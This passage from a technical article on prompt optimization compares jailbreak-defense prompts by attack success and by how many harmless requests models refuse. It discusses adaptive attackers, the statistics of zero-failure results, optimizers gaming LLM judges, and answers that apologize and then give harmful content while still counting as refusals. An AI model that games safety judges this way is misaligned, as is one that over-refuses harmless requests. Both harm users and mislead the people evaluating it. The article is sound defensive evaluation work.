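A prompt that makes a model refuse everything would stop every attack. Developers therefore need to know how many harmless requests a model refuses when given a tuned defense prompt, especially requests that look harmful. For example, the model should still help a student who writes "I bombed my test" and wants to apologize to a professor.

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, measured this with 500 such requests. They compared their own defense, DDPO, with RPO and Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT). PAT, introduced by Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, tunes a fixed prefix on both harmful and harmless requests. DDPO uses a small network that reads the main model's internal representation of each request and inserts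 a vector of numbers into a later layer, so it isn't a prompt in the usual sense.

The training data had 50 examples from two attack methods, and the test covered nine methods with 230 attacks each. The first number in each table cell is the average success rate of the seven attack methods not used in training. The second is the percentage of harmless requests the model answered.

| Model | No defense | PAT | RPO | DDPO |
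|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.7 / 94.5 | 3.4 / 75.8 | 1.6 / 70.6 | 0.8 / 97.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 55.4 / 91.5 | 57.5 / 86.8 | 54.1 / 97.6 | 0.4 / 94.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 28.4 / 90.9 | 12.7 / 79.0 | 1.8 / 11.8 | 0.7 / 95.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.3 / 69.4 | 6.0 / 68.4 | 2.5 / 70.0 | 1.6 / 93.2 |
| OpenChat 7B | 68.2 / 96.5 | 66.3 / 96.2 | 68.6 / 89.2 | 0.9 / 95.6 |

RPO's suffix seems to have disabled Vicuna more than it protected it. Attacks almost never succeeded, but the model answered only 11.8% of the harmless requests. Its accuracy on MMLU's exam questions fell from 54.7% to 26.0%, about what random guessing among four options would give.

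Zhou and colleagues had found much smaller side effects with their own suffix. Vicuna's MMLU accuracy fell only from 50% to 49%, and its rating on a conversation test fell from 6.57 to 5.96 out of 10. They reported no unnecessary refusals. Each team ran its own tuning, so their suffixes may have differed, and they may have scored the answers differently. Small side effects in one run of a safety optimizer don't guarantee small ones in the next.

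Neither PAT nor RPO helped much on DeepSeek and OpenChat. Both did little even against the two attack methods used in training, so the problem wasn't simply a failure to generalize to new attacks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their suffix strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse. If so, a model with little safety training would have little for the suffix to strengthen, and a defensive prompt would resemble the format instructions discussed earlier, which help only when a model has an ability that it doesn't use by default.

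DDPO did far better than the fixed prompts on both measures. In a separate comparison, a version that inserted the same vector for every request let 47% of attacks succeed on Vicuna and 79% on OpenChat, compared with about 1% for the normal version. Adapting the vector to each request therefore seems essential. But the network works with the internal layers of one model, so a developer who switches models has to retrain it.

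Small differences from the undefended models mean little in this experiment. Many of the undefended scores can't come from 230 attacks or 500 harmless requests, because no whole number of cases gives those percentages. Obidov and colleagues probably measured those scores on other test sets. This doesn't affect large differences such as DDPO's, but it could explain why PAT appears to make DeepSeek slightly worse.

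Kaneko and colleagues also checked harmless requests, but they measured perplexity, which doesn't count refusals. Perplexity here reflects how well the model's output fits a reference answer, and lower is better. It improved from 6.8 to 5.9 on GPT-4o mini and from 7.2 to 6.3 on OLMo 2. Those averages could still hide some wrongly refused requests.

### When attackers respond to the defense

Most of the tests in earlier sections assume that new inputs don't depend on the prompt. A question about Wikipedia doesn't get harder because a developer has tuned the system that answers it. But when a request fails, attackers can try another, so the inputs that arrive after a defense is deployed will include more that defeat it.

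Zhou and colleagues reran two attack methods with the suffix in place, so that the attacks could adapt to it. On Vicuna, the success rate of model-written attacks rose from 16% to 20%, and that of search-generated attacks from 0% to 1%. Llama 2 still refused every attack. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two models and two methods that the optimizer had already trained against, and an attacker could use other methods.

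They also argue mathematically that the gain carries over, but they apply Hoeffding's inequality to the tuning examples themselves, where it doesn't hold. Even if it did, 25 examples would give a margin of about 24 points at 95% confidence.

Their published bound for an unfamiliar attacker adds a term that grows with the chance that the new attacker is stronger. As written, the formula gives a better guarantee when a stronger attacker is more likely. This contradicts the accompanying explanation, so the sign is probably an error. Even with the sign corrected, a formula of this kind can't supply the missing number, because nobody knows how strong future attackers will be.

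One possible response is to let the rewriter keep learning. Further learning during the test reduced the success rate by 15 to 23 points compared with the fixed rewriter. But it also changes the system after a developer has tested it, so the old test result gradually goes out of date.

### What zero failures can prove

On JailbreakBench, Zhou and colleagues found that none of the 100 requests produced a harmful answer from Llama 2 with their suffix, whichever of the three attack methods they used. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 3% and n = 100, this is about 4.8%. A developer who wants 95% confidence can therefore rule out only failure rates above

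1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 230 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A 3% failure rate would be excellent for many tasks but may be unacceptable for a safety filter. If a service received 10,000 harmful requests like those in the test, it could answer 300 of them. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of success, 23 attempts would give even odds of at least one harmful answer.

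Rare failures also make improvements hard to measure. Model-written attacks succeeded against Llama 2 on only 4 of the 100 requests before the defense and on none after it. That drop could easily be due to chance.

The 3/n rule also holds only if the developer chose the prompt before the trials. Suppose an optimizer compares 20 prompts that each fail on 2% of harmful requests. If each prompt gets 100 trials and errors are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one shows no failures. If the developer picks that prompt for its perfect record, the record is largely due to luck. Correcting for the 20 candidates with a union bound raises the highest plausible failure rate from 3% to about 6%. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning on instructions from a different source.

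Finally, the rule applies only to requests and attacks like those in the test, so thirty thousand trials with one attack method do not give an upper limit on the failure rate against another.

### When the judge is a model

Researchers usually use a language model or a set of rules to judge which answers are safety failures, because people can't read thousands of answers. If an optimizer chooses prompts by this judge's scores, it may find wording that scores better without making the system safer. If the same judge then scores a new test set, it will make the same kinds of mistakes there, so the false gain will appear to hold on new inputs.

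The judges in PAPILLON make errors that an optimizer could exploit. Li and colleagues asked people to check 50 of the leakage verdicts, and the majority agreed with 86% of them. Most of the disagreements were false alarms. The quality verdicts were less reliable. In another sample of 50, people agreed with only 17 of the judge's 26 passes and 17 of its 24 fails. Since quality makes up half of the score, an optimizer could gain a lot by producing replies that the judge overrates. Li and colleagues did not repeat the check with replies from before and after tuning, so their results don't show whether that happened.

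The usual wording of a refusal is especially easy to mistake for an actual refusal. In the initial training by Kaneko and colleagues, the reward for a harmful request depends mainly on how closely the answer resembles a standard refusal. During use, their system counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of 208 phrases, so an answer that apologizes and then provides the harmful information could still count.

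To guard against this, they scored the final answers with Llama Guard, with a rule-based grader and by similarity to reference texts. Their defense did well on all three, so it probably didn't just teach the model to apologize.

But the graders gave conflicting results for a simpler defense, in which GPT-4 paraphrases each request. Against one attack method on Llama 3, paraphrasing lowered the success rate from 99% to 95% as measured by Llama Guard, but raised it from 82% to 88% as measured by the rule-based grader. With about 2,000 test requests, neither change is likely to be due to chance. Nobody had tuned this defense against either grader, so overfitting to one of them can't explain the conflict. Optimizing a prompt against only one grader could make such a conflict worse.

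### Safety after tuning for accuracy

All the prompts in this section were tuned on metrics that included safety, but most prompt optimization leaves safety out. Agrawal and colleagues tuned for accuracy or instruction following on five of their six benchmarks and report no safety measure for those five. Their results therefore don't show whether tuning a prompt for better search queries also changes how a system handles private details or harmful requests.

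Two results give reason to check whether safety gains survive. With the smallest PAPILLON model, MIPROv2 chose a prompt that leaked more details even though the metric penalized leakage. A metric that covered only quality would not have penalized the leaks at all. The citation checker described at the start improved on its overall metric but caught fewer fake citations.

A tuned prompt can also contain private information, such as the usernames in Dropbox's early prompts. Anyone with access to such a prompt could read those names, no matter how accurate the system was.

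## How can one test whether a tuned prompt's gain is real and portable?

A developer can learn a lot about a tuned prompt from a few hundred labeled examples. The test examples have to be set aside before tuning starts, because no later analysis can repair a test set that has already influenced the tuning.

### The protocol

1. Fix the splits before tuning. Set aside the feedback, selection and test examples, and write down the metric and the main comparison. A developer who does this later may unintentionally choose a split or a metric that favors the new prompt.
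2. Keep related items together. Lumer and colleagues grouped their questions by source article and assigned whole articles to the test set first, then to the selection and feedback sets. Otherwise a prompt could score well because it contains facts about an article that also appears in the test. The same rule applies to messages from one user or paraphrases of one question.
3. Run the optimizer with several seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. One run may be unusually lucky or unlucky.
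4. Score the starting prompt on every split. In one experiment on rating the sentiment of film reviews, *SPLICE* (2026) reports that the tuned prompt scored 59.9 on the selection examples and 56.3 on the test set. That gap of 3.6 points looks modest. But the starting prompt scored 54.0 and 56.2, so a gain of 5.9 points on the selection examples shrank to 0.1 on the test set.
5. Include a plain generate-and-select control with the same selection examples, drafting model and budget. Without it, nobody can tell whether the optimizer's special features helped or whether any method with that many attempts would have done as well. Chen recommends this control, which matched GEPA's average in the audit on one of two models.
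6. Open the test set once. Choose the prompt to deploy by its selection score, then test it together with the starting prompt, the control and the prompts from the other runs. If the results send the developer back to tuning, these examples become development examples and the next claim needs new ones.
7. Add a shifted test set, with harder questions or a different group of users, and run it on the original model. The ordinary test set can't reveal rules that suit only one source of data.
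8. Run the starting and tuned prompts on a second model, using the ordinary test set. Changing the inputs and the model separately makes it clear which one caused a loss.

A careful handwritten prompt is another useful control. Lumer and colleagues built one by deleting the copied answers from their winning prompt and keeping its general rules. On 100 test questions, the rules alone kept a little over half of the tuned prompt's gain. However, their differences from the starting prompt and from the full tuned prompt could each be due to chance. The rules came from the optimizer's output, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer would have thought of them unaided.

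### Comparing two prompts item by item

Suppose the starting prompt gets 180 of 300 test items right and the tuned prompt gets 195, a gain of 5 points. If the two scores came from different sets of items, a difference this large would arise by chance about 20% of the time between equally good prompts. But both prompts answered the same items, which allows a more sensitive comparison:

| | Tuned prompt right | Tuned prompt wrong |
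|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt right | 165 | 15 |
| Starting prompt wrong | 30 | 90 |

The tuned prompt fixed 30 items and broke 15. The other 255 don't help to decide which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 45 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

z = (30 − 15) / √(30 + 15) ≈ 2.24, which gives p ≈ 0.025.

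So a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions of the test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, and they recommend either the one used here or the mid-p version, which gives a p-value of 0.026. They advise against the exact version, which gives 0.036, because it misses too many real differences.

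The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.7 to 9.3 points, so the prompt is probably better, but perhaps only slightly. The number of items whose results changed also matters. If the tuned prompt had fixed 60 items and broken 45, the gain would still be 5 points, but p would be 0.14.

A developer can estimate the required number of test items in advance. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula

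N = (2.8 × s / δ)²,

where δ is the true gain and s is the standard deviation of the differences on single items. With N items, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level. In the example, s is 0.38 and δ is 0.05, so N is about 460. With 300 items the chance is only about 62%. Detecting a gain of 2 points with the same share of changed answers would take about 2,900 items.

These calculations assume the items are independent. Suppose the 300 items are five questions on each of 60 articles, and the changes within an article have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and p rises from 0.025 to 0.13. Kotawala found a similar effect on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. Among the ten top-ranked models, four of the nine differences between adjacent models were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. Grouping the questions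 by subject raised the number to six.

The usual remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole groups instead of single items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question. Allowing for repeated answers to the same item can make standard errors more than three times as large, according to *evalci* (2026), a free software library that handles both paired and grouped items.

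Lumer and colleagues calculated their confidence interval as if each of their 500 test questions were independent, although the questions covered only 254 topics. The conclusion still holds in their main run, because the average reward rose on 166 topics and fell on 80, a split that is very unlikely to arise by chance.

### Why the broken items matter

People may already rely on the answers that the new prompt breaks. The 15 broken items can also have something in common that doesn't show in the average. In Lumer and colleagues' main run, 287 test questions improved and 147 got worse. Most of the largest losses had one cause. The tuned prompt included an instruction to put the answer first, and the system sometimes gave a definite wrong answer where it had given a hedged one with the starting prompt. A developer who reads the broken items can find such a pattern and perhaps fix it.

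A higher overall score can hide new failures, and this is most dangerous with safety cases. Suppose 60 of the 300 items are requests that the system should refuse, and the tuned prompt fixes 2 of these and breaks 10. Correct refusals fall by 13 points while the overall score rises by 5. The loss is unlikely to be due to chance, since the mid-p value for 10 breaks against 2 fixes is about 0.02. The developer should label the safety items before tuning, report them separately and decide in advance how many new failures are acceptable. Even if the system failed on none of the 60 items, a true failure rate of up to about 5% would still be plausible.

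A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the results on some items change even when the prompt does not. *SPEAR* found this with GPT-4o even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimize randomness. A developer can measure this variation by running the starting prompt twice and counting the items whose results change. Running both the starting and tuned prompts several times on the safety items helps to distinguish a new weakness from an occasional error.

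### Recoveries, regressions and leakage

Mitra and Mahmud published item-level results in their October 2026 study of prompt tuning. They call an item that tuning fixes a recovery, an item that it breaks a regression, and the total of the two churn. The table shows their test results, with mid-p calculated from the published counts. The MMLU rows combine six subjects, each tuned in a separate run.

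| Benchmark and model | Test items | Recoveries | Regressions | Net | Churn | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14 | 0.007 |
| MMLU, GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 17 | 8 | +9 | 25 | 0.08 |
| PUPA, GPT-4o mini | 38 | 7 | 3 | +4 | 10 | 0.23 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 | 54 | 0.28 |
| IFBench, GPT-4o mini | 42 | 6 | 4 | +2 | 10 | 0.55 |
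| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0.73 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 13 | 0.79 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 | 0.81 |

Seven of the nine scores rose, but only the first two gains are clearly larger than chance would produce. In five rows, the number of outcomes that changed was at least five times the net change. On the hearsay task with GPT-4o mini, 17 of the 49 outcomes changed, but the score fell by only one item.

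Random variation doesn't seem to explain most of this churn. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on the 42 IFBench items with GPT-4o mini, one outcome changed, compared with ten after tuning. This was a single rerun, and its prompt differed from the starting prompt in the tuning comparison, so it gives only a rough idea of the noise.

Less churn doesn't necessarily mean a better prompt. In another experiment on the hearsay task, Mitra and Mahmud told the optimizer which items its last edit had fixed or broken. Churn on the feedback examples fell from 5.2 to 3.1 items per round, averaged over five runs. But test accuracy ended about 5 points below the starting prompt's, with or without this information.

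In the leakage check described at the start, the tuned hearsay prompt scored 73.4% when Mitra and Mahmud withheld the test cases from the optimizer and 95.3% when they supplied them as feedback. A developer who sees a surprisingly large held-out gain should check whether test examples, or close copies of them, reached the optimizer.

One simple check is to search the prompt for text from the examples. Mitra and Mahmud checked the 19 prompts from their main runs for shared sequences of eight words. Sixteen had none, and the other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or a true-or-false answer pattern. This method misses paraphrases, so they also instructed the optimizer not to reuse a scenario with the names changed.

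### Why both seeds and test items are needed

A large test set gives a precise score for one prompt, but it can't show how good the next prompt from the same optimizer would be. In Lumer and colleagues' three runs, the held-out gains had a standard deviation of 0.026, while the sampling error of each gain was only about 0.014 because each test used 500 questions. Thousands more questions would have reduced the sampling error but not the differences between the three prompts.

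Extra runs can't make up for too few questions either. With 50 questions, the sampling error would have been about 0.045, and much of it would remain after any number of runs because the questions would be the same each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes this *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions, from *prediction noise*, which comes from variation in a model's answers. Repeating a test on the same questions reveals only prediction noise.

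*ESPO* reports that its method scored an average of 3.8 points higher than GEPA over three runs of each optimizer, with standard deviations between runs of 1.2 and 1.8 points. The paper concludes that the lead is too large to be noise. But this comparison accounts only for noise between runs, not for the chance that a different set of questions would have favored GEPA.

When new questions are hard to get, averaging the scores of several answers to each existing question can help detect smaller differences. For HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models must typically differ by 11 points for a statistically significant result if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over several answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

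Three runs are a reasonable minimum, though they give only a rough idea of how much the gain varies. The developer should report all of them. The average gain shows how well the optimizer usually does, and the gain of the prompt chosen in step 6 shows what users will get. Picking the run with the best test score would favor lucky results, which the test set is meant to guard against.

### A quick test before tuning

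The full protocol is expensive, so it helps to know early whether tuning is worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues, who likened prompt optimization to a coin flip, propose a *headroom test*. A developer drafts 10 to 20 prompts, scores them and the starting prompt on 20 held-out questions, and proceeds with tuning only if the best draft beats the starting prompt by more than 2 points. They estimate the test takes ten minutes and costs $5.

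The quick test reportedly separated the one task where tuning helped Claude Haiku 4.5 from the three where it didn't, but its rule was derived from those same four tasks. The best gains were 6.8 points on the successful task and 1.1, 0.7 and 0.6 on the others, so any threshold between 1.1 and 6.8 would have worked equally well. Those gains also came from full optimization runs with about 100 candidates each, measured on 100 questions, which is a much less noisy comparison than the quick test.

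Twenty questions are too few for a 2-point threshold. If answers are marked right or wrong, each is worth 5 points, so a draft passes by getting one more question right than the starting prompt. Suppose the starting prompt and 20 drafts all have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors. The best draft will beat the starting prompt about 92% of the time. Graded scores vary less, but if each draft's score on a question typically differed from the starting prompt's by about 5 points, the best of 20 drafts that are no real improvement would still gain 2 points on average.

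A pass is therefore weak evidence by itself. Comparing the best draft with the starting prompt on 100 or more new development examples makes it more informative. A failure is stronger evidence that simple redrafting won't help, since no draft beat the starting prompt even by chance, but an optimizer that learns from detailed feedback might still succeed. The test takes little effort and can reveal an obvious omission, such as a required output format, but its result shouldn't be treated as conclusive.

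### After a change of model

When the model changes, the developer should run three prompts on the new model with the same test items: the starting prompt, the old tuned prompt and a newly tuned one. This allows three comparisons:

| Comparison on the new model | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Old tuned prompt minus starting prompt | The transfer gain: whether the old prompt is still worth keeping |
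| Newly tuned prompt minus old tuned prompt | The benefit of tuning again |
| Newly tuned prompt minus starting prompt | The full benefit of tuning for this model |

Suppose the starting prompt scores 66, the old tuned prompt 70 and the newly tuned prompt 73. The old prompt has kept a gain of 4 points, and tuning again adds 3. With 300 items and 15% of the answers changing between prompts, the margin of error on each difference is about 4 points, so neither gain is certain. If the starting prompt had scored 72, the old tuned prompt would probably be lowering the score, and the new one's 1-point gain would hardly justify tuning again.

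GEPA's guidance is to rerun the optimizer on the new model. This produces the third prompt but doesn't compare it with the other two. Also scoring the old prompt on the old model shows whether users will lose anything from the switch as a whole.

A difference that isn't significant doesn't prove that two prompts are equally good. Even if the old and new prompts had identical scores in this example, the true difference could be up to about 4 points either way. A developer who wants to keep the old prompt should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable. Ruling out a loss of more than 2 points would take about 1,400 items if the measured scores were equal.

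### What to disclose

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the differences between models with their standard errors, not just separate scores. Chen asks for the costs of the search as well, and Mitra and Mahmud for item-level changes. A report on a tuned prompt should include:

- the size of each split, how the developer grouped related items, and which examples the optimizer could read;
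- the scores of the starting and tuned prompts on the selection, test and shifted sets;
- the results of every optimizer run, and the rule for choosing the final prompt;
- the numbers of candidates, rollouts and tokens and the total cost, for both the optimizer and the generate-and-select control;
- the numbers of fixed and broken test items, with a confidence interval for the gain and separate counts for safety cases;
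- the exact versions of the models and any judge, and the number of excluded items;
- the full text of the starting and tuned prompts;
- how many times anyone scored a prompt on the test set before the final comparison.
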